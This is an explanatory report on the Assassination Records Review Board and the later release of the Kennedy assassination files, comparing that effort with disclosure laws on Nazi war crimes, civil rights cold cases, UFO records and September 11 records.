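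Once agencies could predict how the board would vote, many released documents rather than prepare evidence for claims they expected to lose. The board called these consent releases. In this way it influenced far more records than it could have examined. The incentive worked only because agencies believed that the board would otherwise order the release and that the president would probably not overrule it.

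### A harder test than the ordinary rules

Clear and convincing evidence is a demanding legal standard, and an agency cannot meet it just by showing that harm is more likely than not. Congress considered and rejected that easier test, and its committees instructed the board in their reports to disregard "speculative" harm.

The Freedom of Information Act, like the Kennedy act, puts the burden of proof on the government, but it does not let a judge weigh the public's interest in a properly classified record. The Kennedy act required the board to weigh that interest and made the board's judgment of it final, because an agency is badly placed to judge the public's interest in its own mistakes.

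President Clinton's 1995 executive order also seemed to favor disclosure, because it set a rule for declassifying records after 25 years. But agency heads decided which records to exempt, and the board found them reluctant to release their secrets. The board complained that nobody independent reviewed those decisions. That was a little unfair, since an appeals panel, ISCAP, already existed by then, but its members represented the agencies.

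The board applied its test most strictly to the core files on Oswald, his killer Jack Ruby and the official investigations. The act also covered everything that earlier inquiries had requested, including personnel files that spanned whole careers but touched on the assassination at only one point. The board relaxed its demands for such marginal records in November 1996 and revised the rules again in April 1997, because it could not have finished otherwise. Staff still had to read every page, but agencies no longer had to prove, for example, that an informant in these files was alive. A few records that seemed irrelevant stayed closed in full. These shortcuts were sensible, but they depended on the board's guess about which records historians would later find important.

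### Appeals to the president

From early on, the FBI often appealed the board's decisions to President Clinton. In August 1995 it asked him to overrule the board on four records about informants and five containing information from a foreign government. In May 1996 it appealed over 17 more, which showed that it had watched Soviet, Cuban, Czechoslovak and Polish diplomats in the 1960s. It argued that disclosure would expose its methods and damage foreign relations. The board answered that officials had already disclosed the methods and the targets. The Church Committee, for instance, had described the program for recording the information on the outside of mail to the Soviet embassy.

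The White House returned these disputes without ruling on them, telling the FBI to produce specific evidence and asking the board to reconsider. The FBI then withdrew its appeals on the 17 surveillance records and agreed to release most information of that kind. The outcome suited the board, but it also showed that a president could avoid the embarrassment of releasing or suppressing a record by sending both sides back to negotiate.

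In the appeal over the foreign government's information, the FBI asked whether that government would object to an official disclosure, even though the FBI had publicly announced their relationship more than 30 years before. The government said it would object. The board pointed out that by asking, the FBI had created the diplomatic problem it was warning about. After State Department officials and the American ambassador joined the talks, the foreign government agreed to release almost everything and asked only to withhold one employee's name, which the board accepted.

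The CIA threatened to appeal over the locations of its stations but never did. The board thought agencies hesitated because asking for a president's personal decision used up political capital. That is plausible, though the CIA also won some important arguments without an appeal. It persuaded the board, over the dissent of some members, to withhold references to its cooperation with foreign intelligence services.

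Two appeals were still undecided when the board closed. In one, the FBI objected on privacy grounds to releasing information about a prominent critic of the Warren Commission. The other concerned notes on people the Secret Service had considered possible threats to Kennedy in 1963. Some of the notes included details of their mental health. The board voted in April 1998 to release the names. The Secret Service appealed, submitting letters from mental health professionals that it had never shown the board, and argued that disclosure would damage its cooperation with such professionals. The act gave the president 30 days to decide but set no penalty for missing the deadline, and by September the White House had not answered.

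### What the board released

The board voted on more than 27,000 records that agencies had previously released only in part or not at all, and it got agencies to consent to releasing over 33,000 more. It held its votes in 48 closed meetings, an average of more than 560 votes per meeting. The members cannot have studied most of these records themselves. They set the rules and decided the hard cases, and their staff handled the rest.

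People usually quote a larger figure, the more than four million pages in the Kennedy collection at the National Archives, with what the board called "remarkably few" deletions. This figure exaggerates the board's contribution. The collection includes material that was already public, such as 98% of the Warren Commission's records, and nearly every document appears at least twice. The number of records on which agencies gave way, either after a board vote or by consent, is a better measure of what the new law added.

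Some of the records were important. The board released 99% of a House committee report on what the CIA had known about Oswald's visit to Mexico City weeks before the assassination. It also released FBI records on the bureau's attempts to follow him in Europe. And it obtained notes that a Dallas police captain and an FBI agent had made while questioning Oswald, though researchers had believed no original notes existed.

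The board sometimes acted more like an inquiry. It took testimony from ten people who had taken part in Kennedy's autopsy and five doctors who had treated him in Dallas, to clear up contradictions in the medical record. But Congress had not asked it to solve the murder, and the board drew no conclusion in its final report about who was responsible.

### Lost time and lost records

The act required the president to nominate members within 90 days. Bush lost the election a week after signing it and nominated nobody, and Clinton made no nominations until September 1993. The members took office on April 11, 1994, almost 18 months after the law passed. They had only a little money from the White House budget until Congress provided funds that October. They also had to find secure offices and wait for staff clearances, so serious review began only in early 1995. The law had originally given the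 board two years, with an option for a third, but that period began before the board existed. Congress reset the start date in 1994 and added a final year in 1997.

Agencies started on their files before they knew what the board would require. The FBI processed the papers it had once shown the House committee, then had to review every page again under the board's stricter standards. The act gave agencies 300 days to finish, and none did. In that time, the FBI was supposed to process nearly 800,000 pages and fill out a separate form for every document. The forms took a great deal of labor, and the board later advised Congress to consider carefully before requiring them again, since describing whole folders might have helped researchers more.

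Congress had also made no provision for delays when agencies referred records to one another. The board tried three remedies. It managed some referrals itself, which was faster but took up its staff's time. It sent late agencies what it called dunning letters, warning that it would vote to release the record if they missed a deadline, and these worked well. It had the most success with six joint sessions at its offices, where reviewers from every interested agency cleared a set of records in a day or two. Reviewers were also more willing to release a document once they saw that colleagues from other agencies had agreed to it.

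The most serious failure came in January 1995. About a week before the board's staff first contacted the Secret Service, the agency destroyed reports on its arrangements for protecting Kennedy during some of his trips in the autumn of 1963, although the act had ordered that "no assassination record shall be destroyed". The reports filled two boxes, according to On the Trail of Delusion, a blog about the assassination. *Trail of Destruction, Pt. 12* (Nagle, 2024) calls the destruction illegal. One folder covered a canceled trip to Chicago. The Secret Service told the board that this folder would have held only a preliminary report, if anything, but the board could not check because the folder had been destroyed.

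The act already required agencies to submit doubtful records to the board, although the Secret Service might have argued that nobody had yet defined an assassination record, since the board's rule was still five months away. The board could only demand an explanation, because the act set no penalty for destroying records, and its final report covered the destruction in a single paragraph. In a documentary series years later, Tunheim recalled that the destroyed records concerned threats to Kennedy and that the Secret Service had fought their release. He seems to have conflated the destruction with the dispute over the names of people who had threatened the president, because the Secret Service would have had no reason to fight the release of records it had already destroyed.

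Other records had been destroyed long before the law was passed in 1992, so it could not recover them. The Army destroyed its intelligence file on Oswald in 1973. In 1974 an official ordered the destruction of the minutes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, including those from 1963.

The board also had no power over foreign governments. It sought records from Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Mexico and got very little. It particularly wanted the Soviet secret police's extensive surveillance files on Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union.

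### Sworn statements about the search

An agency could also defeat the law by not looking for records, and the board worried that uncooperative officials might wait for the board to close. In late 1996 it required each agency to submit a compliance declaration signed under penalty of perjury. According to the board's chapter on the program, each agency had to certify that it had searched thoroughly, reviewed what it found and prepared it for release, answered the board's requests for more records, and sent everything to the National Archives.

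The board's staff questioned agencies about their work before accepting these statements. The Defense Intelligence Agency had sent about one box of material in 1993. In 1997 the staff found that the agency had not checked all its archives, and the agency then went through the relevant files from before 1965 page by page and found more. The National Security Council had done nothing until the board contacted it that year, but it then cooperated fully and found minutes of high-level meetings on Cuba and Vietnam.

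The declarations could not prove that a search was complete. The Office of Naval Intelligence admitted in its declaration that it had not reviewed some of its records, and it could not find its director's files for 1959 to 1964. The Air Force signed its declaration but then did not act on a further request about the office of the president's pilot and the Air Force's historical archive. The Internal Revenue Service had supplied only a draft when the final report went to press. But later researchers can see from these statements where each agency looked and which files it failed to find, and without them they could not tell whether a gap in the records had been concealed.

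### What the board recommended

The Assassination Records Review Board's closing chapter, *Review Board Recommendations*, makes ten proposals. Several defend the board's basic design, recommending that any future body be truly independent and rest on a statute with a presumption of openness, clear standards, enforceable decisions and enough money. The board argued that standards set only by executive order would have limited its power to compel disclosure. It also suggested that later reviewers save time by adopting its common law of past decisions, require compliance declarations, and reduce referrals by holding joint sessions or agreeing on standard substitute language.

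The board's members openly criticized the law, above all its deadlines. The fixed closing date led key staff to leave for secure jobs and encouraged agencies to delay. The members proposed that a future board close only when it, Congress and the White House budget office agreed that the work was done. This would remove agencies' incentive to stall, though a board with no closing date would have less reason to hurry.

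The act would remain in force after the board members left, but they also worried that nobody would clearly have the job of arguing for openness if an agency objected to a scheduled release. They asked Congress to give the National Archives the authority and money to carry out the board's decisions, to keep the burden of proof on the agencies in any later appeal, and to let the four professional associations that had suggested board members oversee the process.

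Two of the board's proposals applied to government records beyond those on the assassination. One called for narrower exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act and independent review when agency heads exempt records under the executive order on classification. The other called for fewer officials with the power to classify, fewer grounds for classifying, shorter periods of secrecy, more use of substitute language and more money for declassification.

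The board's remaining recommendation was to use the same model again, but only in extraordinary cases where the government's actions were especially controversial. Critics had complained that reviewing one subject so closely was too expensive and took effort away from the general declassification of old records. The board replied that secrecy about Kennedy's death had also cost money and had damaged public trust. That may justify the expense in this case, but the board acknowledged that the Kennedy files had an unusual advantage because earlier investigations had already gathered many of them in one place. A board for a subject that nobody had investigated would have to start by finding the records.

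## Did the Kennedy records law deliver after the board closed?

When the review board closed on September 30, 1998, it left the National Archives with more than 300,000 catalogued assassination records. Tens of thousands of them still had words, paragraphs or whole pages missing. The law stayed in force, but nobody had the board's power to order an agency to open a file, and few new records came out over the next 19 years. The law had set October 26, 2017, 25 years after President Bush signed it, as the date for opening everything the board had agreed to withhold.

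### The deadline and the way around it

A president could keep a record closed beyond that date only by certifying that secrecy was still necessary because of an "identifiable harm" to military defense, intelligence operations, law enforcement or foreign relations, and that the harm was grave enough to outweigh the public's interest in disclosure. The National Archives quotes this requirement in its *JFK Assassination Records Processing Project*. Personal privacy was not on the list, although it had been one of the board's grounds for withholding. The deadline did not cover tax information, material under court seal, or papers whose donors had set their own conditions.

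The records would open if a president did nothing, whereas most secrets stay closed by default. But agencies could ask the president for more time, and, as the board had feared, no official had the job of opposing those requests.

In October 2014, the Archives assigned four archivists to prepare for the deadline and wrote to warn the agencies. In 2015, Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, reported that about 41,000 records were due to open, including 3,603 that the public had never seen even in part. Later counts come from the Archives and the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2025* (2025). The foundation runs an online archive of assassination records, and its writers doubt that Oswald acted alone.

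| Date | Records with passages removed | Records withheld in full | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 37,000 | 3,603 | Unredacted |
| April 2018 | 15,834 | 520 | National Archives |
| December 2021 | 14,236 | 515 | National Archives |
| Late 2023 | about 2,500 | 515 | Mary Ferrell Foundation |
| April 2026 | a handful known | about 500 | Mary Ferrell Foundation |

From 2018 on, all the records withheld in full were in the exempt categories, and most concerned taxes. The figure of 2,500 for 2023 is an estimate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2024) put the number at 3,500, and the Mary Ferrell Foundation used a similar figure until March 2025, when it realized that its figure predated the 2023 releases.

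### How two presidents postponed it

President Trump at first gave the impression that he would release everything. On the day of the deadline, the Archives posted 2,891 records, and Trump issued a "temporary certification" that let agencies keep withholding whatever they had asked to withhold. The act's clause does not mention temporary certifications. White House officials told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that some of the remaining documents dated from as recently as the 1990s and concerned confidential informants and help from foreign governments.

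Agencies had 180 days to review the withheld material again. The Department of Defense (2018) told the Archives that its records were "not directly related to the assassination" but included parts of active war plans and sensitive nuclear weapons information. On April 26, 2018, Trump postponed the release of the remaining material until October 2021. The oldest document still partly withheld was from 1943, when Kennedy was a naval officer in the Pacific.

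The deadline still had a large effect. It forced agencies that had ignored these files for two decades to justify withholding each one or release it. Between July 2017 and April 2018 the Archives opened 13,371 documents in full, far more than it had in the years since the board closed.

President Biden postponed the records' release again in October 2021, but he required agencies to justify what they withheld. According to the National Archives' 2021 update, each agency head had until December to sign an unclassified letter explaining what the agency wanted to withhold. The agency also had to supply an index giving its reasons for each record and propose a date for release or another review. The Archives then checked every deletion. If the Archives objected, the agency had to drop the deletion or refer it to the president. This restored part of the board's procedure, but the Archives could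 only object.

The Mary Ferrell Foundation argues that neither president met the law's standard, because both cited national security without identifying a specific harm. The law's wording supports the foundation, since the standard applies to "each assassination record". Biden's indexes came closer to what Congress wanted, but the agencies wrote them and he certified the results in bulk.

In December 2022 the Archives posted another 13,251 records, and Biden placed the rest under what the White House called transparency plans. Five agencies each wrote a plan, and the CIA's covered 3,538 of the 3,886 documents. The plans set conditions for release instead of dates. The State Department, for example, would release its 29 records once it judged there was "a very minimal likelihood" of harm. Once a condition was met, the National Declassification Center would review the record with the agency,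 without the president's involvement. On June 30, 2023, Biden announced that his latest certification was the last the act required.

In *State of the JFK Releases 2023* (2023), the Mary Ferrell Foundation accused him of ending the act's requirements without asking Congress to repeal it. The plans do seem to have had that effect, whether or not he intended it. The act required a record to be opened unless a president intervened, but the plans kept it closed until an agency decided that the danger had passed.

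The foundation and two of its members had sued in October 2022 to enforce the act. The case grew to cover the transparency plans, the withholding of Congress's own records after 2017, and the government's failure to look into missing and destroyed files. It was still going in the spring of 2026, though new releases had made several of its claims moot. The foundation believes the pressure helped. Even so, after more than three years, most of the documents had come from the White House rather than through a court enforcing the deadline.

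### The 2025 releases

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14176. It gave officials 15 days to plan the "full and complete release" of the Kennedy records, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). On the evening of March 18, the Archives posted 2,182 files in two batches. WPXI's *63K once-classified pages from JFK assassination released* (2025) reported about 63,400 pages that night, while the National Archives (2025) later said it had released over 80,000 pages in less than 24 hours. Most of the files were already public in redacted form, and the new versions removed the redactions.

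Jefferson Morley, a journalist and vice president of the Mary Ferrell Foundation, called the release the best news since the 1990s but said that two-thirds of the promised files were missing (Fortune, 2025). More files followed over the next two weeks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection* dates the release of every record withheld for classification to March 18, which is too early, because the Mary Ferrell Foundation still counted more than 50 documents with deletions at the end of 2025. The Archives re-released most of those in full on January 30, 2026, bringing the total since the order to 2,709 documents and nearly 100,000 pages. More than half of the documents were the CIA's.

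The president who had postponed these records twice in his first term opened nearly all of them within months of starting his second. The law had not changed in between. The deadline made agencies review their files, but the release of the last few thousand documents depended on what the president wanted.

Nobody can say exactly what is still closed. The act required a central catalogue of every record, but the Archives' version leaves out all records from five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Secret Service. Some documents it lists as fully open contain deletions. In 2025 the Archives released the minutes of a 1962 meeting of the president's intelligence advisers. The minutes had not appeared in any release since 2017, and other paper files may have been missed too. Only about 30% of the collection is available in the foundation's online archive, although the Archives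 had planned to finish digitizing everything by late summer 2023.

On November 30, 2026, the House task force led by Representative Luna published a staff report on the files. The House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report* gives the report's conclusion that the mandate for full disclosure "has not yet been fully met". *New JFK Assassination Report Released* (Mollman, 2026) lists some of the gaps. Six items are missing from the CIA's file on a Dallas radio station owner who knew Jack Ruby, and the Archives cannot locate more than 300,000 working file folders. The CIA replied that it had fully complied with the law. The act remains in force until the head of the Archives tells Congress that every assassination record is available, and the task force thinks nobody can say that yet.

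### The officer the CIA put in charge of the files

The deadline did nothing to release records that agencies had never handed over to the board. The most troubling of these concern a CIA officer named George Joannides.

From late 1962 into 1964, Joannides oversaw the Cuban Student Directorate, a CIA-funded group of anti-Castro exiles. Members of the group encountered Oswald in 1963 and publicized his support for Castro. When the House committee was reinvestigating the assassination in the late 1970s, the CIA made Joannides its liaison to the investigators without telling them about his earlier job. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee, one former investigator recalled that the staff had been getting complete files until Joannides arrived, and that files then came late, with "obvious things missing from them".

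The review board did no better. Its former chairman, John Tunheim, told the task force that "the CIA misled us". The board saw what looked like an ordinary personnel file, with details of Joannides's pay and when he had left the agency. It relied on the CIA to explain why he mattered.

Morley had been pursuing the story since the 1990s, when former members of the group told him that their CIA contact called himself "Howard" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The agency denied for years that Joannides had used that name. In July 2025 it released about 40 documents on him. One was a January 17, 1963 memo arranging a false driver's license for him under the name Howard Gebler, according to Axios' *CIA admits shadowy officer monitored Oswald before JFK assassination, new records reveal* (2025). Another was a recommendation that he receive a medal, which mentioned his work with the House committee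 and is listed in the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *George Joannides*.

The progress reports on the student group for the 17 months when Joannides ran it are still missing. Morley takes this as a sign that the operation was "off the books". Harrelson, who noted the gap in a memo about the files, disagreed. He pointed out that the students knew Joannides by his cover name and that Joannides had a driver's license. The CIA has suggested that the reports may never have existed, which is hard to believe because the group received substantial government money.

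None of this implicates the CIA in the murder, and the task force did not claim that it did. An agency that ran a secret propaganda operation might have hidden the officer's name out of habit. But the CIA let a man with a personal interest in the answer decide what investigators could see, and 20 years later it kept the next group of investigators from finding that out. Sworn statements about an agency's search offer little protection against this, because the agency decides which files are relevant. A new board would at least need to know the earlier jobs of the people who answer its requests.

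The FBI's omission may have been more innocent. In February 2025 the bureau said it had discovered about 2,400 new records on the assassination (AARP, 2025). It released a few hundred documents in June, and FBI files made up most of the January 2026 release. Because most Kennedy records exist in more than one copy, the number alone doesn't show how serious the lapse was. But the board had asked every agency in the 1990s to swear that it had searched thoroughly, and by 2025 no board existed to ask the FBI where these records had been.

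### Social Security numbers

The March 2025 files also contained hundreds of Social Security numbers, many belonging to living people, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. A thief who has someone's number and date of birth can often borrow money in that person's name. Good Morning America (2025) repeated an early count of more than 200 people, mostly former congressional staff. The files also gave dates of birth for more than 80 of them, all born between 1930 and 1952. The task force's report later put the total at more than 400.

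Some of the victims had tried to work for the review board. KSL's *People named in JFK documents not happy personal information was released* reported that one document gave the numbers of more than two dozen people who had applied in the 1990s for clearances to review Kennedy records.

The Archives began screening the files for Social Security numbers the day after it published them, and the government promised new numbers to everyone affected who was still living. Joseph diGenova, a former Trump campaign lawyer whose number was released, planned to sue and blamed incompetent reviewers rather than haste (New Ulm Journal, 2025). The author Gerald Posner, who believes that Oswald acted alone, thought the release had been rushed. The evidence favors Posner. Davisson told the task force that the Archives ordinarily treats these numbers as exempt from disclosure (*Testimony of John Davisson*,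 2025), so its staff knew what to look for but did not have time to look.

Part of the problem dates from 1992, when Congress left privacy out of the reasons a president could use to withhold a record after 25 years, perhaps because it assumed that the people named would be dead or no longer care. But someone who worked for a congressional committee at 30 in 1977 was 78 in 2025. Read literally, the act gave the president no ground for protecting that person's Social Security number. The sensible remedy would have been to separate personal identifiers from everything else before lifting the deletions. That would have delayed the release slightly, and historians would have lost nothing.

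### Did release restore trust?

Gallup has asked Americans since the week of Kennedy's murder whether one man was responsible or others were involved. The share who thought others were involved was 52% in November 1963, 81% in 1976, 74% in 1983, 77% in 1992 and 75% in 1993, the year before the board started work. It was still between 74% and 81% in the early 2000s, after the board had released millions of pages. It was lower in 2013 and stood at 65% in 2023, according to a Gallup article reprinted as Sharyl Attkisson's *(Gallup) 65% of Americans think Kennedy assassination involved a conspiracy* (2023).

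The polls cannot establish that the board failed at first or that it succeeded later. They are years apart, and there is no comparison group of Americans who never heard about the releases. By 2013 many people who remembered the murder had died, and Stone's film was more than 20 years old. Even the largest change in the series is hard to explain. Gallup linked the high figure of 1976 to the House committee's finding of a probable conspiracy, but the committee did not report until 1979. The Church Committee's revelations fit the date better, as does the first national broadcast, in 1975, of a bystander's film of the shooting.

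Gallup's question is also the wrong one for this purpose. A person can believe that the files are now open and still believe in a conspiracy, as the Mary Ferrell Foundation's writers do. Honest disclosure can also lower trust when it exposes deceit, and the Joannides documents give readers more reason to doubt the CIA. Pollsters would learn more by asking the same people, before and after a release, whether they thought the government had disclosed what it knew. The Gallup series includes no such comparison, and its 2023 poll preceded the 2025 releases.

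### What historians learned, and whether the secrets deserved keeping

The files have added more to historians' knowledge of Kennedy's government than of his death. The board opened May 1963 plans for withdrawing American troops from Vietnam and a 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage violent incidents and blame them on Cuba as an excuse to invade. The 2025 releases added detail on covert operations. In them, the National Security Archive found a full account of how the CIA secretly financed a 79-day general strike in British Guiana through an American labor federation to destabilize the colony's elected government.

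The files also changed what is known about the CIA and Oswald. Richard Helms, a senior CIA officer who later became director, told the Warren Commission in 1964 that the agency's information on Oswald before the assassination was "probably minimal". The task force counted at least 180 pages of it, and found that more than 20 CIA employees had drafted or signed reports about him between 1959 and 1963. The last deletions in that early file were not removed until April 2023. This disclosure is close to what a delayed accounting is supposed to provide, but it took almost 60 years.

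No release has proved a conspiracy. The Washington Examiner's *JFK files provide inside look at CIA’s shadowy Cold War history* reported that nothing in the first 64,000 pages released in 2025 challenged the conclusion that Oswald acted alone. The Mary Ferrell Foundation, which would have welcomed such evidence, agrees that there was no "smoking gun". Most of the restored passages named an agent, an operation or a friendly government.

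The Archives predicted in 2017 that most of the remaining material would be tangential to the assassination, and it was. Defenders of the long delay can fairly argue that the board had picked out what mattered in the 1990s and that the public lost little by waiting for the rest. Morley drew the opposite lesson. He complained of "rampant overclassification of trivial information", implying that nobody should have spent decades protecting it.

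Morley's argument is stronger on the law, because the act allowed secrecy after 2017 only to prevent a grave and identifiable harm. A passage can be irrelevant to the assassination and still be dangerous to release, like a page from a current war plan or the Social Security numbers, which were about as trivial to history as anything in the collection. But many of the deletions protected no such information. For more than 60 years the CIA hid over a page of a 1961 memo in which Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, complained that intelligence officers under diplomatic cover often made up half the staff of an American embassy. The CIA also kept deleting passages from an FBI memo about a Soviet officer in Mexico City, releasing slightly fuller versions in 2018, 2022 and 2023, even though its own copy of the memo had been public in full since 1998.

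## What happened when other records were opened by law, with and without a strong board?

The Kennedy law encouraged people who wanted other secrets opened, and several copied all or part of it. Congress has since passed laws to open records on Nazi war criminals, unsolved civil rights killings and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote in 2024 that Congress had not successfully ordered another such review, but that overlooks the first two laws. The Epstein law came later. These efforts differed in who made the decisions and in what happened when an agency refused, so they give some idea of how much a strong board matters.

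### Nazi war crimes

In October 1998 President Clinton signed the Nazi War Crimes Disclosure Act, which told agencies to find and release nearly all their remaining classified records on war crimes by Germany and its allies. A second law in 2000 covered Japan explicitly. Congress had the president set up an interagency working group rather than a board of outsiders. The group had officials from seven agencies and three public members, so the agencies that held the files, including the CIA and the FBI, had a majority. It could search for records and recommend their release, but an agency head could withhold a record after finding that disclosure would harm a specific interest. The agency head then had to report the decision to Congress.

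Agencies had long withheld any file that touched on intelligence sources and methods, however old it was. The law required them to have evidence that releasing the particular information would harm national security today. Steven Garfinkel, acting chair of the Interagency Working Group for more than five years, gives an example in its *Final Report to the United States Congress* (2007). For at least 25 years, the National Archives had asked the CIA for the operational files of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency that closed in 1945. The CIA had resisted largely because the files might harm its relations with foreign governments. Under the new law it released the last 1.2 million pages, which showed how closely the office had worked with British intelligence. Garfinkel called it "preposterous" to think that disclosing this threatened current cooperation with Britain.

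The CIA was less willing to open its own postwar files. In 2002 it announced it would stop following the criteria all the agencies had shared since 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Nazi Files Released*. It argued that belonging to the SS or the Nazi party did not by itself make someone a war criminal, so the law did not cover the files of many people it had employed. A spokeswoman for Senator Mike DeWine, the Republican who sponsored the law, complained in JTA's *CIA to release more Nazi documents* (2005) that on this view "we'd almost have to have Nuremberg again". The agency also said its right to protect sources and methods allowed it to withhold information about what these people had done for it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *CIA to release details of Nazi hirings*.

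The argument about membership had some merit, since the law concerned people who had taken part in persecution, and not every party member had. The claim about sources and methods was much weaker, because Congress had written the law to end that kind of blanket exemption. But the group could not overrule the CIA on either point. Elizabeth Holtzman, a public member and former congresswoman, told VOA that the agency's position had been "we're just not telling you this, period".

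DeWine then threatened to call the CIA's director, Porter Goss, before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In early February 2005 the agency conceded both points in a letter to the group. Congress extended the group's life the next month, and in June 2006 the CIA opened another 174 files, or about 27,000 pages. The National Archives' *New Records Now Available as a Result of IWG Extension* (2006) puts the CIA's earlier releases at 60,000 pages, so the new files increased the total by almost half. One of the new documents showed that West German intelligence had told the CIA in 1958 that Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, was living in Argentina under a false name. Israeli agents captured him there two years later.

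By 2007 the two laws had opened more than 8.5 million pages. The National Archives' *IWG Presents Final Report to Congress on the Largest Single-Subject Declassification Effort* (2007) puts the cost at about $30 million across the government, or roughly $3.50 a page. The group also hired independent historians, who published a book on the new files in 2004, while releases continued. The historians and the group's members agreed that the records added detail to the history of the war without overturning it. People who had hoped for a large release on Japanese atrocities were disappointed, and Garfinkel explained that few American records on the subject had still been classified.

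Garfinkel thought the most important lesson was that "disaster does not befall America when intelligence agencies declassify old intelligence operations records". He ran the project, so he is not a neutral judge, but he had also spent 22 years heading the office that supervises classification. The lesson seems right for records half a century old, and he extended it only to records of similar or "somewhat more recent" age.

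### Civil rights cold cases

The Civil Rights Cold Case Records Collection Act of 2018 follows the Kennedy law far more closely. It covers government records on unsolved racist killings and other civil rights violations from 1940 through 1979. Its independent board votes on deletions in the same way, and agencies can appeal to the president. It has the strongest legal powers of any board since the Kennedy board.

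No records were released until almost six years after President Trump signed the act in January 2019. Trump nominated no members to the board, and the Senate confirmed the first four, chosen by President Biden, in February 2022. The act had originally given the board four years, with an option for a fifth, so most of that term had passed before it had any members. Congress extended the term in late 2022 through a bill that Senator Ossoff's office describes as a joint effort with Senator Ted Cruz. Congress also provided a single appropriation of $8 million for fiscal 2023.

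The first release, on October 30, 2024, consisted of 69 pages on the 1945 death of Hattie DeBardelaben, a 46-year-old grandmother from Alabama. "I finally know what happened," her granddaughter told CNN. The Civil Rights Cold Case Records Review Board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 9,081 pages released in the year to September 2025, on 31 incidents. More than two-thirds concerned one case, the lynching of 14-year-old Emmett Till in 1955.

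By then the board had voted on nearly 7,000 requests to withhold a passage and had rejected about three in five of them, while agencies had withdrawn another 1,416. At first the agencies either proposed no deletions or accepted the board's rulings. In March 2025 the board told the agencies that it had rejected deletions in the records of three incidents, and gave them 30 days, later extended to 60, to hand over the pages or appeal. The National Archives replied that it would not appeal. The Justice Department and the FBI did not appeal either, but they kept the pages. They did the same with six more incidents in May, and in July, two days before a meeting to resolve the dispute, they pulled out.

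The board reported in January 2026 that 10,082 pages it had unanimously voted to open were still closed, more than it had released. Part of the dispute is about informants who have died. The board wants to name them, as the Kennedy board did, and the FBI objects. The act makes the president the final judge, but only when an agency appeals. An agency that does nothing can therefore keep a record closed without defending its reasons. The board took the matter to the White House lawyers and was still waiting for an answer when it published its report.

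The board also lost about 30% of its staff in 2025 because of a government-wide hiring freeze and a program that encouraged federal employees to resign. The board wanted to answer questions from victims' relatives and ask them for photographs, but the FBI decided that privacy law prevented it from sharing the relatives' contact details.

The board had spent about $3.7 million by September 2025, or about $400 for every page released. That is more than a hundred times the Nazi project's cost per page. The comparison is harsh because the board's figure includes setting up the board and reviewing pages that the Justice Department and FBI were holding back, and because researchers had to identify each victim and look for surviving relatives.

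In April 2026 the board ruled on 4,808 pages about three more incidents, according to the Civil Rights Cold Case Records Review Board's *Notice of Formal Determination on Records Release* (2026). But it must close by January 2027 unless Congress acts. The Senate unanimously passed a four-year extension in December 2025, and the bill was then pending in the House, according to LegiScan's *Civil Rights Cold Case Records Collection Reauthorization Act* (2025). A House committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 4 in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy. The text passed by the U.S. Senate (2025) would also stop agencies from using the Freedom of Information Act's personal privacy exemption for cold case records made before 1990, but it would not by itself make them obey a ruling they had not appealed. By September 2025 the board had asked for records on 145 incidents and had identified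 another 750.

### UFO records

In July 2023 Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed the UAP Disclosure Act, which would create a board for government records on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. They took much of the bill's wording from the Kennedy law, including its presumption of openness and its board's powers. The UAP board would have nine members, including a scientist or engineer and an economist.

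The bill went further than the Kennedy law on private companies. It covered records held by anyone who had worked under a government contract, because believers in a cover-up suspected that defense contractors were hiding the most important evidence. It also required the government to use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation, to acquire any "technologies of unknown origin" and any biological evidence of non-human intelligence in private hands.

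The Senate passed the proposal as part of the annual defense bill, but that December negotiators from the two chambers removed the board, its subpoena power and the eminent domain clause. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames Senate Republicans. Schumer blamed House Republicans at the time, which fits better with the fact that the Senate had already passed the measure. The eminent domain clause was easy to attack because it seemed to assume that alien material existed, and the Pentagon's UFO office reported in March 2024 that it had found no evidence of any. But the rest of the proposal did not depend on that clause, and even people who dismiss the subject could have wanted a board, since it could have shown that they were right.

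The version that became law requires agencies to gather their UAP records and send them to a new collection at the National Archives. Records must be released within 25 years of their creation, unless the president extends that limit. Until then, the agencies decide what to postpone, and nobody outside can check whether they have found everything. The Archives has since opened the collection. Schumer and Rounds tried to revive the full proposal in 2024 and 2025 but failed. In February 2026 President Trump said he would direct agencies to start releasing their UAP files, so for now disclosure depends on him.

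### The September 11 records

The Public Interest Declassification Board can only advise. Its governing law, which opens with the U.S. Code's *§3355. Findings* (2023), leaves agency heads free to classify information and keep it classified. The board can recommend special searches to the president, and since 2010 individual members of the responsible congressional committees have been able to ask it to consider particular records. Congress let the board's authority expire, so it did not legally exist for most of 2019, until Congress revived it that December.

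The board campaigned for years to open two sets of records that the September 11 commission had left behind. One was a 7,000-word summary of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report that the president receives each morning. It covered every brief from the three years before the attacks that mentioned Al-Qaida, Osama bin Laden or Afghanistan. The other was the commission's notes of interviews with senior officials.

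In *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board explains that it asked for the summary instead of the briefs because reviewing all the briefs would have involved many agencies and a large volume of very sensitive material, and because researchers could use the summary to decide which briefs to request. This was good judgment, since a board that can ask for records but not order their release does better with a small request that is hard to refuse.

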